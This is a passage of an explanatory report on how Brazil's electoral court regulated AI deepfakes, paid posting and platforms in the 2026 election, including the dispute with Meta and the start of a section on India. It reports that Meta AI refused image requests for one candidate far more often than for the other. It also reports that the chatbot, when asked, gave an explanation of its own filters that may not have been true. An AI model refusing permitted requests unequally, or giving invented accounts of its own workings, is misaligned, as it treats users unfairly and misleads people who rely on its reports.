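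Judges can also shift the burden of proof to the person who posted a clip if the claimant would find it excessively hard to prove that the clip is synthetic. The judge may then require the poster to show how and at what stage they used AI, and that the information is true. This helps candidates targeted by convincing fakes, but a comedian without a lawyer may also have to document how he made a satirical clip.

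Of the practices the rules cover, paid posting is the closest to a domestic influence operation. An older provision barred campaigns from hiring people to post political content on their own profiles. The 2026 text extends the ban to competitions, rankings and prizes, though unpaid posting remains legal. Artigo 19 (2026), the Brazilian branch of a free-expression group, called rewarding posts this way paid outsourcing with elements of a game, and noted that several civil society organisations had asked for the change. A recent example came from the 2024 race for mayor of São Paulo, when Pablo Marçal's operation rewarded followers whose clips of him drew the most views. An electoral judge suspended his accounts that August.

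| Subject | 2024 rules | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes that help or harm a candidacy | Ban in campaign advertising, even with consent | Same text; the court defined "deepfake" on 1 September |
| Other synthetic content | Label naming the technology | Declaration field for promoted political posts |
| Days around the vote | No special rule for AI | Blackout on new AI content showing candidates or public figures |
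| Chatbots | No campaign chatbot may pose as a candidate or other real person | No AI service may recommend or rank candidates |
| Platforms | Liability for leaving up listed kinds of content | Longer list, near-copies, compliance plans |
| Proof | Normally the claimant's task | Judge may shift it to the poster |
| Paid posting | Ban on hiring people to post | Ban extends to contests and prizes |

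The rules on campaign advertising still leave a large gap because they do not apply to messages that individuals exchange consensually in private or in restricted groups. This protects private conversation, but much of Brazilian politics takes place in WhatsApp groups, and the resolution largely does not cover fakes that circulate only there.

A judge can order content removed and set daily fines for disobedience. The Elections Law provides fines of 5,000 to 30,000 reais for some online violations, which is little for a presidential campaign. The resolution treats the use of prohibited deepfakes as abuse of power and misuse of the media, for which a candidate can lose their registration or office. Knowingly spreading false facts about a candidate is also a crime, punishable by two months to a year in detention or a fine, according to another set of TRE-MT slides. Prosecutors have to prove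 that the person knew the claim was false and that it could influence voters. The judges were unsure how severely to punish campaigns that used AI, according to Fuzeira (2026), in *O que esperar do veredicto do TSE sobre o uso de deepfakes*.

### The Fortaleza endorsements

Evandro Leitão of the Workers' Party (PT) won the 2024 runoff for mayor of Fortaleza, in the north-east, by less than one percentage point. During the campaign, a social media post used altered images and voices of international public figures to make it seem that they supported him. The regional court ruled in his favour. Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva of the TSE reversed that decision, and on 8 May 2026 the full court unanimously rejected Leitão's appeal (TSE, 2026).

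The judges accepted the regional court's findings of fact but changed its legal conclusion. According to the ruling's summary, the ban is "objective". A judge must find that an advertisement contains a manipulated image or voice and aims to help a candidate, but need not ask whether anyone believed it. On this reading, it would not have helped Leitão to show that voters took the endorsements as a joke.

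The sanction was a fine, which became final at the TSE more than eighteen months after the vote. A campaign in a race that close might well accept such a fine as a cost. The threat of losing office would deter far more, but judges are understandably reluctant to overturn a result over a single clip.

### The football video

On 13 June 2026 Lindbergh Farias, a PT congressman with about 727,000 Instagram followers, posted a fabricated video of a football match. In it, realistic likenesses of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Farias beat political opponents, including Senator Flávio Bolsonaro. The caption called the Bolsonaro family a criminal gang. The senator's Liberal Party (PL), which complained about the video, put its views at 30,600.

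Justice André Mendonça, the court's vice-president, ordered Instagram to take the post down within 24 hours. In the TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), he treated satire and football metaphors as protected but objected to the combination of lifelike images, a hostile electoral message and no AI label, because people watch short clips without context and with little attention. Farias could still make the same criticisms and repost the video with a clear label. Mendonça refused the party's requests to block copies automatically by digital fingerprint and to alert other platforms in advance, since a broad filter might block journalism about the dispute.

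All seven judges upheld the order on 14 August, but Floriano de Azevedo Marques gave different reasons. He considered the missing label and the invented content separate violations. He argued that attributing words to someone who never said them is false in itself, whether the content flatters or attacks, and that a judge should not have to decide whether it could mislead anyone. The two positions led to different results two and a half weeks later.

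### The avatar at the convention

Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019 to 2022, could not run in 2026. In 2023 the TSE had barred him from office, and in 2025 the Supreme Court had sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison for attempting a coup. By July 2026 he was serving the sentence under house arrest on humanitarian grounds. On 25 July an AI avatar with Bolsonaro's face and voice addressed delegates at the PL convention that chose his son Flávio as the party's presidential candidate.

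The avatar described Bolsonaro as "imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision" and asked supporters to receive Flávio "with open arms", according to TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026). The party streamed the event on YouTube. A federation of the PT and two smaller left-wing parties asked the TSE to remove the video and fine Flávio, arguing that it was a prohibited deepfake and campaigning before the permitted date.

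The judges disagreed throughout August. Lima (2026), in *TSE flutua entre divergências internas sobre o uso da IA nas campanhas*, reported that Nunes Marques, by now the court's president, wanted at least minimal consensus before a public session because he feared an open split would weaken the court just before the election. She described the judges as starkly divided according to who had appointed them. Jornal de Brasília's *Avatar de Bolsonaro causa atrito entre TSE e STF* (2026) reported friction with the Supreme Court as well, with warnings that interference by Justice Alexandre de Moraes could hamper the fight against false news before the vote.

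On 25 August Mendonça proposed that content should count as a banned deepfake if it is lifelike enough to pass for an authentic record, whatever tool produced it, according to *Brazil's electoral court is still arguing over what a deepfake actually is* (Ribeiro, 2026). ISTOÉ's *Deep fake eleições* (2026) presented the proposal as a search for clarity and legal certainty, while Borges (2026), in *André Mendonça propõe amenizar entendimento de deepfake*, saw it as a loosening of the rule.

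The court decided on 1 September, in the third week of the official campaign. Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) sets out the votes:

- By 4–3, the judges rejected the federation's request. Nunes Marques, Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira formed the majority against Cueva, Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha.
- By 5–2, they held that the deepfake ban covers only campaign advertising. Aranha joined the majority on this point.
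- By 4–3, they held that streaming a party convention does not automatically turn an endorsement made there into early campaigning. Judges must look at its content, language, audience and context.

They also defined a deepfake as synthetic content that is realistic enough to simulate a real record and that creates, reproduces or alters the image, voice or expression of a living, dead or fictitious person. The definition excludes stylised avatars, drawings, caricatures and technical improvements to picture or sound, according to Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha* (2026).

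The avatar went unpunished because the party showed it at its own convention. Although it was lifelike, Nunes Marques reasoned that a message of support to party members is not necessarily advertising to voters, and that the avatar had not explicitly asked for votes. *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro* (Abrão, 2026) reports that he called the convention a closed event despite the YouTube stream. The dissenters answered that even if the video was lawful in the hall, it became unlawful once the party broadcast it on social media.

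The dissenters have the stronger argument about the stream. Conventions are partly staged for the public, and a party that wanted to reach only its members would have had little reason to stream on YouTube. The football case makes the majority's position harder to defend, because that video also appeared before the official campaign and the same court treated it as early campaign advertising. The cases differ in that Farias posted to the general public and attacked an opponent. Even so, the court counted a satirical football match as campaigning but not a former president's endorsement of a presidential candidate.

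Party loyalty explains only some of the votes. Bolsonaro had appointed Nunes Marques and Mendonça to the Supreme Court, and Lula had named Azevedo Marques and Aranha to the TSE. But Lula had also appointed Toffoli, who voted with the majority. Five weeks earlier, the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026) had reported him praising the strictness of Brazil's AI rules at a seminar in the Dominican Republic. The PT president Dilma Rousseff had appointed both Ferreira and Cueva to the Superior Court of Justice, and they voted on opposite sides. None of the reasons reported on either side concerned AI companies or investment.

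### What each test would catch

To protect voters, the majority of the judges wanted to stop deception, while Cueva and Azevedo Marques wanted to keep invented speech out of campaigns altogether. The two tests produce different results in ordinary cases.

| Test | Avatar at the convention | Lifelike fake endorsement in an advertisement | Obvious cartoon of a rival speaking invented lines in an advertisement |
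|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: lifelike synthetic image or voice, in campaign advertising only | Allowed | Banned | Allowed with a label |
| Cueva: synthetic content meant to help or harm a candidacy, however crude | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Azevedo Marques: invented speech with an electoral aim, whether or not it could mislead | Banned | Banned | Banned |

Cueva's test is the easiest to apply, because a judge does not have to estimate what viewers believe. Its drawback is that it restricts satire. It also leaves few cases where a label would be enough, since nearly all AI-generated campaign material is meant to help or harm someone. Azevedo Marques's version is slightly narrower because it targets fabricated speech, so a synthetic landscape behind a real candidate would still need only a label.

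The majority's test leaves more room for jokes and keeps a role for the labelling rule. But it depends on how realistic a video looks, and reasonable people can disagree about that, often after watching a compressed clip on a phone. As AI tools improve, more campaign videos will also be realistic enough to fail the test at each election, even if the rule stays the same.

Mendonça had let Farias repost the football video with a label. But under the new definition in the September thesis, a lifelike synthetic video of Flávio Bolsonaro in campaign advertising, made to harm his candidacy, appears to meet every condition of the ban, and a label is no defence. The PL's avatar clip would have the same problem if the campaign reused it as an advertisement.

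### How much AI content circulated

The fact-checking agency Lupa counted 1,423 AI-made posts about the election, or about 20 a day, between 16 August, when the official campaign began, and 24 October, the day before the runoff. Fifty-four percent of the posts had no label.

Like any fact-checkers' tally, the total is surely too low. The true unlabelled share could be higher than 54 percent, because unlabelled fakes are harder to spot than labelled ones, or lower, because fact-checkers go looking for deceptive posts. The figure also does not measure lawbreaking, since the labelling duty applies only to people responsible for campaign advertising. It does suggest that a great deal of synthetic election content reached Brazilians without the notice the court wanted them to see, but it does not show whether a notice would have changed what they believed.

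The court's removals are narrower than the resolution might suggest. In the football case, the order covered a single web address and any repost by Farias. The post went up on 13 June, and the full court confirmed the order two months later, although the temporary order applied in the meantime. The TSE was far more aggressive for a few weeks in 2022. Ten days before that year's runoff, it gave platforms two hours to remove posts it had ruled false, with heavy fines for each hour of delay.

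### The digital militias

Brazil's best-known domestic influence operation predates generative AI and also involves the Bolsonaro family. In July 2020 Facebook removed 73 Facebook and Instagram accounts and 14 pages, some of which had posed as news outlets. It linked the network to people associated with Jair Bolsonaro's former party and to employees in his office and the offices of his sons Flávio and Eduardo and two state legislators. Journalists and former allies had already described a group of presidential aides, nicknamed the "office of hate", who coordinated online attacks.

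The official inquiries began at the Supreme Court in March 2019, when its president, Toffoli, opened an investigation into false news and threats against the court. Prosecutors had not requested it, and Toffoli chose Moraes to lead it. In July 2021 Moraes opened a separate inquiry into "digital militias", to establish whether an organised group was producing, spreading and financing attacks on democratic institutions.

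The inquiry eventually led to convictions, though indirectly. In May 2023 police working on it arrested Mauro Cid, Bolsonaro's former aide-de-camp, over forged vaccination records. His phone contained material about overturning the 2022 election, and he later agreed to cooperate. The resulting case ended with Bolsonaro's conviction in September 2025. A month later a Supreme Court panel convicted seven more people, whom prosecutors had accused of spreading false claims about voting machines and organising attacks on military commanders who would not join the plot.

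These were convictions for trying to overthrow the constitutional order. Brazil has no specific offence of financing mass electoral deception. Congress passed one in 2021, with a sentence of one to five years, but Bolsonaro vetoed it. In May 2024, with Lula in office, Congress let the veto stand. The veto's supporters argued that the offence was vague and would criminalise opinion, which was a serious objection. Many of the legislators who voted also depended on networks that the law might have reached, but AI investment was not a factor in the decision.

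In October 2021 the TSE unanimously found insufficient evidence to annul Bolsonaro's 2018 victory because of bulk WhatsApp messages, but warned that future candidates could lose office for similar conduct. In June 2023 it voted 5–2 to bar him from running until 2030, after he used a meeting with foreign ambassadors to attack the voting system. Nunes Marques dissented, and Azevedo Marques voted with the majority.

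The 2026 resolution gives judges tools against such networks that they lacked in 2018. Besides the ban on paid posting, it lets them remove a demonstrably false or automated profile if it is repeatedly used to commit electoral crimes or spread claims that the courts have found false. The account holder must have a chance to defend it. These tools work on visible accounts, but parties that pay real people in cash to post under their own names, or that operate through private groups, are still hard to catch.

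### A court that writes, applies and judges

The critics' legal case begins with Article 105 of the Elections Law. In his March vote, Nunes Marques cited it as a duty to issue "all the instructions necessary", but an ellipsis in his quotation replaced the words that bar the court from restricting rights or creating sanctions not found in the law. It is at least debatable whether a ban on consensual deepfakes, a blackout on labelled content or a limit on what chatbots may answer merely carries out a 1997 statute. If these are new rules in substance, Congress could not have imposed them so close to an election because of the one-year rule, which exists to stop anyone from changing the terms of a contest at the last moment.

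Defenders reply that the law already punishes abuse of power, misuse of the media and knowingly false claims, and that the court has only specified how people commit these offences with new tools. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in 2022, when it upheld the two-hour removal rule. That ruling carries less weight than usual because three of the TSE's judges always also sit on the Supreme Court. Moraes was president of the TSE during the 2022 election while also running the digital militias inquiry.

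A different objection to the avatar ruling is that the court changed its reading of the ban during the election year, so candidates could not have known in July which version would apply to them. In May, in the Fortaleza case, the court had called the ban objective, but by September it required realism. Nunes Marques wrote the March resolution, presided over the court in September and drafted the opinion that narrowed the ban. Toffoli, who had meanwhile replaced Cármen Lúcia, the lead drafter of the 2024 rules, cast one of the four majority votes. A legislature can also reverse itself, but only by passing a law, which under the one-year rule would not apply until a later election.

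Critics on the right used to complain that the court removed too much content. In 2026 the left lost and complained that the court had allowed a deepfake. The same powers made both outcomes possible, so trusting the court with them means trusting whichever judges hold a majority.

But the court's record does not look like that of a captured institution. Within four months, with a PT president in office, the TSE upheld a fine on a PT mayor, took down a PT congressman's video and refused to punish the PL's presidential candidate. Three years earlier it had barred the PL's leader from office. Itabira Online quotes a lawyer for a broadcasters' association who praised the court for holding platforms responsible without a specific law, but broadcasters are not neutral, since they compete with those platforms for audiences. The stronger argument for the court is that its judges do not run for office,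 while the legislators who would otherwise write the rules do. In 2024 those legislators had a chance to outlaw paid mass deception and did not.

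## Brazil: AI investment, platform liability and the 2026 dispute with Meta

Until September 2026, the electoral court's AI cases were mostly disputes between politicians. In October, between the two rounds of the presidential election, the court confronted Meta, whose chatbot, Meta AI, runs on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The government had spent two years offering the industry money and tax relief, so if wanting AI investment makes a state lenient with technology firms, that leniency was likely to show in this case.

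### What the government offers AI companies

Brazil's July 2024 Artificial Intelligence Plan, known by its Portuguese initials PBIA, budgets about 23 billion reais for 2024 to 2028, then worth roughly $4 billion. The largest share, 13.8 billion, goes to AI projects in companies. Another 5.8 billion goes to infrastructure, including a supercomputer that the government wanted to rank among the five most powerful in the world. Work on regulation and governance gets 103 million, less than 0.5% of the total. Much of the budget is credit that companies have to repay, so the plan costs the treasury less than the full 23 billion.

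In September 2025 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva introduced Redata, a special tax regime for data centres, by provisional measure. It suspended several federal taxes on servers and other equipment, as well as import duty where no Brazilian equivalent existed. In return, operators had to reserve at least 10 percent of the new capacity for the domestic market, spend 2 percent of the equipment's value on research and development in Brazil, and use clean power. A provisional measure takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress converts it into law within 120 days, not counting the recess, so legislators had until late February 2026.

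None of these conditions concerned what a company shows to voters, so a company that ran both a data centre and a social network could claim the tax relief without promising anything about the social network.

### The clause that senators took out of the AI bill

Bill 2338 of 2023 would be Brazil's first general AI law. It sorts AI systems by risk and would require anyone who develops or uses a high-risk system to document it, assess its impact and keep a human in charge. An earlier draft classified the systems that large platforms use to recommend and distribute content as high-risk. Opposition senators, including members of the PL, the Bolsonaro family's party, objected that this would open the way to censorship, and technology companies also opposed it. The rapporteur, PL senator Eduardo Gomes, removed these systems from the high-risk category before the Senate passed the bill in December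 2024.

The Senate's text also leaves rules on content moderation and recommendation to a separate law. It kept a duty to put an identifier in synthetic content so that others can trace its origin. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

The senators who argued for removing the clause cited free expression, and they belonged to the opposition, which was not running the investment programme. The removal still mattered for elections. In October 2026, Lula's lawyers tried to show that Instagram's recommendation system treated their candidate unfairly, and an impact assessment of that system would have been close to what they needed.

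### What platforms are liable for since June 2025

Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet, gave platforms a strong safe harbour. Under Article 19, a platform was liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. The exception was intimate images published without consent, which platforms had to remove after a notice from the victim.

On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled, by eight votes to three, that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. The judges replaced the single rule with several, which apply until Congress passes a new law.

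| Kind of content | Before the ruling | After the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Insults, slander and other offences against honour | Liability after disobeying a court order | Same, though a platform may remove the post on request |
| Most other crimes and unlawful acts; fake accounts | Liability after disobeying a court order | Liability after ignoring a notice |
| Paid advertisements and promoted posts; networks of bots | Liability after disobeying a court order | Presumed liability, even without notice, unless the platform shows that it acted diligently and promptly |
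| Attacks on democracy, terrorism, incitement to suicide, hate crimes, child sexual abuse and some other grave content | Liability after disobeying a court order, apart from intimate images | Duty to prevent mass circulation; liability for a systemic failure |
| Email and private messages | Liability after disobeying a court order | Same |

Since the ruling, a victim of a fraudulent investment scheme can sue Instagram for the loss if a user paid to promote a video selling the scheme with a minister's cloned voice. The victim no longer needs a judge to order the video's removal first, and Instagram has to prove that it took reasonable care. The old rule still applies if the same video circulates only in a family's WhatsApp group.

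The exception for offences against honour protects criticism of politicians, since a mayor cannot have an unflattering post deleted just by calling it slander. The exception for private messages leaves the same gap as the electoral court's rules, which largely do not cover closed groups.

The Supreme Court also left electoral law and the TSE's resolutions in force as special rules, so a campaign deepfake falls first under Resolution 23.755 and its companion texts. Two of the three dissenters, Nunes Marques and Mendonça, led the TSE by the time of the 2026 election.

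All these rules deal with unlawful posts that a platform leaves online. The dispute with Meta was about a candidate's lawful posts, which his campaign said the platform showed to too few people.

### The complaint and the order of equal treatment

Senator Flávio Bolsonaro won 47 percent of the vote in the first round on 4 October and Lula 45 percent, so the two went to a runoff on 25 October. According to Dias (2026), in *Meta Moderation Failures Loom Over Brazil’s Runoff Presidential Election*, Meta blocked advertisements from the official account of Lula's party, the PT, before the first round.

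Lula's campaign accused Meta of election interference on Saturday 10 October (AFP, *Brazil's Lula accuses Meta of election interference*) and took the matter to the TSE. The filing, described in *Brazil's Lula wins electoral court challenge against Meta* (Savarese, 2026), alleged that Meta had reduced the reach of Lula's campaign material and ordinary posts without justification, while accounts linked to Bolsonaro drew audiences comparable to those of global celebrities. It also alleged that Meta AI in WhatsApp refused to make campaign images of Lula but made them for Bolsonaro. The PT said Bolsonaro's videos had received 2.6 times as many views as Lula's, although Bolsonaro had fewer followers.

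Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze, who handled the case, gave Meta 48 hours to explain. He noted that the alleged events took place in an environment that only Meta controlled (Richter, 2026, *TSE manda Meta esclarecer restrições a postagens da campanha de Lula*). Federal prosecutors opened their own inquiry on 14 October.

On 15 October Bellizze ordered Meta to treat the two candidates equally. Meta could not limit the spread of political posts, hide them from searches or remove them if this favoured one candidate over the other, and Meta AI had to treat requests about both in the same way. Meta faced a fine of 500,000 reais for each day it disobeyed. The full court endorsed the order, which came to contain seventeen measures. The order was based on a provision of the court's advertising resolution that gives platforms a duty of care towards the electoral process.

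Equal treatment can mean equal rules or equal reach. If Instagram shows posts more widely the more people share them, a candidate whose supporters share twice as much will reach far more people under the same rule. The order required equal rules, but the Lula campaign had also wanted Meta to double the reach of its content to make up for lost exposure. Bellizze granted the request only in part, requiring Meta to deliver the paid promotion that the campaign had bought and not received. That shortfall could be measured, but no one knew how many unpaid views Lula had lost, if any, so doubling his reach could have created a new imbalance in the last ten days of the race.

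### Meta's explanations

Meta denied any political bias, but in its first reply to the court it acknowledged errors in view counts and in Lula's advertising account, according to IstoÉ Dinheiro's *Meta nega ao TSE favorecimento a Flávio Bolsonaro e reconhece falhas* (2026). ABC News' *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* (2026) describes the fuller account Meta gave on 16 October.

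Two of the faults were global. One froze the view counters on Instagram's short videos in more than 100 countries, though Meta said it still showed the videos normally. The other stopped some users for a day from turning existing Instagram posts into advertisements. Meta also admitted that Lula's advertisements had stopped for an hour, and said that about 70 percent of the measures against his accounts followed court orders (Morales, 2026, *Meta Admits Lula Glitches, Denies Bias*).

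The 70 percent figure is plausible, since the TSE and the regional courts order many removals during a campaign. But Meta would still have decided on almost a third of the measures itself, and the figure means little without the equivalent for Bolsonaro's accounts.

Meta attributed the chatbot's behavior to a loophole involving common first names combined with ballot numbers. Users who typed "Flávio" and "22", the PL's number, got a campaign image with the candidate's real face, while the chatbot refused requests for Lula. A filter that blocks candidates by name could well produce this result without any political intent, because "Lula" almost always means the president while millions of Brazilians are called Flávio. Dias reports that Meta AI made images of Lula for users who were outside Brazil or disguised their location, so the block applied specifically to Brazil. That suggests a filter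 built for the election, perhaps to comply with the TSE's restrictions on AI, that blocked images of Lula but barely restricted images of Flávio.

Meta said it had closed the loophole for Lula first and for Bolsonaro a day later. Dias found that he could still get the tool to produce images of Bolsonaro with little effort after Meta announced the fix.

Meta did not explain why its systems had recommended Bolsonaro's Instagram and WhatsApp channels. The court's rules require platforms to keep candidates' official profiles out of their recommendations. If Meta applied that rule to Lula but not to Bolsonaro, the difference could have mattered more than a frozen counter, because recommendations bring in people who do not already follow a candidate.

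The same day, the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo published leaked internal messages in which Meta employees acknowledged that restrictions had kept Lula's campaign from promoting certain posts. Engineers insisted in the messages that system failures and automated errors were the cause. The leak supports parts of both accounts. It confirms that the restrictions were real, and the engineers, who were writing to colleagues, had less reason than Meta's press office to invent an innocent explanation. But these employees may not have known every cause.

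Lula's lawyer Angelo Longo Ferraro later put the campaign's best argument to the court, that Meta called each incident an error but did not explain why the errors all hurt the same side. This pattern would be strong evidence if the list of errors were complete, but Lula's campaign compiled the list and had no reason to look for errors that hurt Bolsonaro.

### What outsiders could check

Anyone with WhatsApp could test the chatbot by typing the same request with each candidate's name and comparing the results, and a great many Brazilians did. The columnist Thais Bilenky of the news site UOL asked Meta AI to explain the discrepancy, and it replied that an automatic safety system had blocked one request and allowed the other. That reply is weak evidence, because a chatbot usually has no information about the filters around it and may produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

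Meta's own data later confirmed the testers' findings. Before the company corrected the tool, Meta AI refused 24.7 percent of image requests for one candidate and 98.1 percent for the other, according to the court's summary of its ruling in TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026). The summary does not name the candidates, but the higher figure must be Lula's if Meta's description of the loophole is right.

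The claims about reach were much harder to test. A view count reflects the quality of a video, audience size, paid promotion, repeat views and the platform's ranking decisions, and outsiders see only the total. Meta argued that the third-party measurements ignored repeat views and differences between the campaigns' digital strategies (Richter, 2026, *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições*). Either factor could produce a large gap without any interference, but a biased ranking system could also produce one. Distinguishing between these explanations requires Meta's logs of how often it offered each post to users and which filters it applied.

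The complaints from ordinary users have a different problem, which is that people chose whether to report. CTRL+Z, the non-profit that Dias directs, opened a survey after the first round and collected more than 1,100 reports of blocked accounts, removed posts and sudden drops in reach. Over 90 percent came from Lula supporters. Some reports describe obvious mistakes, such as Meta classifying activists' posts as child abuse material or terrorism. But if Meta wrongly restricted the same share of accounts on both sides, and Lula supporters were nine times as likely to fill in the form, about 90 percent of the reports would still come from them. By mid-October the accusation against Meta was a theme of Lula's campaign, so his supporters had more reason to respond.

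The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms. Brazil has no general equivalent, so its researchers depended on what Meta chose to release.

### Nine days of disputed compliance

The seventeen measures also covered older problems with campaign rules. Meta had to finish investigating 255 profiles that the Lula campaign called inauthentic, check the labels on 1,204 posts, block election advertisements from people not allowed to buy them, and remove new synthetic content during the blackout around the vote. The court thus relied on Meta, the defendant, to investigate a possible domestic influence operation on its own platform.

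On 19 October Bellizze ordered Meta to prove that it was treating the candidates equally and threatened a larger daily fine (Jordão, *TSE manda a Meta comprovar que dá igualdade de tratamento*, 2026). Protesters gathered outside Meta's offices in São Paulo that day. The PT's communications secretary, Éden Valadares, said that the company was disobeying the court (Jornal de Brasília, *Campanha de Lula recorre ao TSE para acusar Meta de descumprir ordem*, 2026), but Meta told the judges that it had complied (Panho, *O que a Meta disse ao TSE sobre suspeita de favorecimento*, 2026).

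Two days before the runoff, a second judge intervened. *Entenda acusações de favorecimento a Flávio que a Meta deve explicar* (Patriolino, 2026) reports that Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, the electoral inspector-general, gave Meta and X 24 hours to explain how they distributed political content and used AI, and to answer a claim that they had removed journalists' posts. Outside experts could not have tested the companies' answers before the polls opened.

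### The runoff and the refusal to concede

Lula won on 25 October with 51.79 percent of the valid votes, a margin of more than 4.4 million. Analysts credited a huge mobilisation of his supporters online and in the streets, according to ABC News' *Brazil fines Facebook $1.3M for failing to comply with court orders* (2026). The dispute with Meta may have helped. At a rally nine days before the vote, a supporter held a sign promising to reach the goal and then double it, a pun on *meta*, the Portuguese word for goal. The complaint was therefore useful to the campaign whether or not it was true. Lula's win does not show that Meta's errors were harmless, because no one knows what the margin would have been without them.

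PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) reported that Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for the vote to be annulled. He objected to longer polling hours. On the afternoon of the vote, Supreme Court Justice Cristiano Zanin extended voting nationwide by two hours, to 7 p.m., after reports of public transport failures in Salvador, São Paulo and other cities. Lula's team had asked for the extension. Zanin had been Lula's personal lawyer before Lula appointed him to the court in 2023, which made the decision easy to attack.

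Capoccia (2026), in *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione*, cites lawyers who told the BBC that the extension had no legal basis. The electoral code voids votes taken outside the set hours and requires a new election if this voids more than half of the country's votes. Electoral prosecutors had opposed the extension, but their opinion reached the TSE after Zanin had decided. The TSE had also begun publishing partial counts at 5 p.m. before holding them back, so some late voters could have seen early results.

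Zanin relied on an earlier Supreme Court decision that public authorities must provide free transport on election days. Bolsonaro's team had also asked for longer voting hours that afternoon because of heavy rain, which weakens his claim that the extension was a trick. Nunes Marques, whom Jair Bolsonaro had appointed to the Supreme Court, said the extra hours did not change the outcome. Judges on both courts ruled out annulment, and the PL accepted defeat, although its candidate did not. Flávio Bolsonaro left for the United States. Capoccia writes that he went to escape an investigation into money laundering and tax evasion.

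Synthetic media played only a minor role in this dispute. Capoccia describes deepfakes of journalists and AI avatars of invented analysts on both sides, but Bolsonaro's case for annulment did not depend on any of them.

### The fine

After the vote, Meta submitted its own reach data to contest the claim of bias, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Meta diz ao TSE que não favoreceu Flávio Bolsonaro em 2026* (2026). On 10 November the TSE unanimously fined the company 7.5 million reais, about $1.3 million, for complying late and incompletely. The fine covers three days at 500,000 reais a day and the six days up to the runoff at one million a day.

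| What the court had ordered | What the judges found |
|---|---|
| Lift the wrongful restrictions on Lula's advertising account | Done |
| Deliver the promotion that his campaign had paid for | Done |
| Check the labels on 1,204 posts | Done |
| Suspend advertisements from unauthorised buyers | Done late |
| Finish the inquiry into 255 suspect profiles | Done late |
| Stop reducing the distribution of political content | Partly done; Meta offered only general assurances |
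| List every suspended advertisement | Partly done; about a fifth of the entries were incomplete |
| Apply the same criteria to both candidates in Meta AI | Partly done |
| Hand over technical data on reach and on the chatbot's filters | Partly done |
| Report within 48 hours on the steps taken | Not done |

Meta did best on tasks that the Lula campaign could check for itself, such as restoring the campaign's advertising account, and worst on explaining its own systems. Bellizze complained that some of the material arrived in a foreign language, as aggregate figures or as generic statements.

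The judges did not find that Meta had tried to help Bolsonaro. Bellizze wrote that such a conclusion would need compelling evidence of intent, in full proceedings. The campaign had used a summary procedure designed for quick rulings on illegal advertising, which does not allow expert examination and requires the complainant to submit proof at the outset. This suits cases about a poster or a video, which a lawyer can attach to the complaint, but works badly when the proof is on the defendant's servers. The court judged compliance from the documents in the file, including confidential ones, without a technical inspection.

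The vote was unanimous, which makes a partisan explanation of the fine unlikely. Nunes Marques and Mendonça both voted against Meta, although they had voted to keep the platforms' old safe harbour in 2025 and had joined the majority that spared Flávio Bolsonaro over the avatar. The $1.3 million fine is a weak deterrent. Meta's revenue in 2024 was $164.5 billion, or about $1.3 million every four minutes, and a company that preferred to keep its ranking data private could easily pay that amount at every election.

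Richter reports that the court's investigation into whether Meta favoured a candidate will continue with no deadline. By 14 November the company faced eleven cases at the TSE over the presidential election, according to Imirante's *Meta é alvo de 11 ações no TSE sobre eleições presidenciais* (2026).

### Whether the search for investment held anyone back

The TSE acted against Meta within hours of the complaint and increased the pressure as the vote approached. Its orders and ruling do not mention investment. The judges do not answer to the ministries that run the AI plan and the tax regime, so a company's plans to build in Brazil give them little reason to be lenient.

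The government's conduct is harder to interpret, because it had no motive to protect Meta. The complaint came from the president's coalition, and the errors it described hurt the president. A better test would be a case in which a platform's faults helped the incumbent while its owner was negotiating a data centre, but Brazil has had no such case. Lula has, however, issued decrees on platform accountability despite objections from Washington.

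More computing capacity would not have helped the court either. Redata can bring servers to Brazil, but Instagram's ranking system is no easier for a judge to inspect if it runs in Ceará instead of Virginia. The TSE lacked a legal right to inspect the system, experts to do it and a procedure that allowed time for their findings. In its November ruling, the court called for audits and effective oversight of platforms' algorithms, and civil society organisations wrote to Lula asking for regulation of the platforms.

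## India: AI investment and the three-hour removal rule

In India, a civil servant or a senior police officer can tell a platform to remove a post, whereas judges settle most disputes over campaign posts in Brazil. Since 20 February 2026, platforms in India have had three hours to comply. The government announced the three-hour limit on 10 February, nine days after it proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies that use Indian data centres, and six days before it opened an international AI summit in New Delhi. The decisions made in those weeks should show whether the hope of AI investment made the government lenient with platforms.

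### What the IndiaAI Mission pays for

In March 2024, the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (a crore is ten million), then worth about $1.25 billion. The budget allocated about 44 percent to computing capacity and 0.2 percent, or ₹20.46 crore, to "safe and trusted AI", which includes work such as deepfake detection. Brazil's AI plan gives governance a similarly small share.

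Private data centre companies supply the GPUs, and the mission subsidises start-ups, universities and public bodies that rent them. The first target was 10,000 GPUs, and Business Standard counted more than 38,000 by mid-2026. On 17 February the government promised another 20,000, according to the trade magazine Elets eGov.

The official price of GPU time is ₹65 an hour, or about 70 US cents. According to the technology site veda.ng, that price applies to entry-level chips, while the government's May 2025 tender listed Nvidia's H100, a chip commonly used to train large models, at ₹153. The site also cites an Economic Times report that users were running only 7,418 of 33,099 committed GPUs, or 22 percent. If that figure is right, Indian developers lack something besides chips, perhaps money or engineers.

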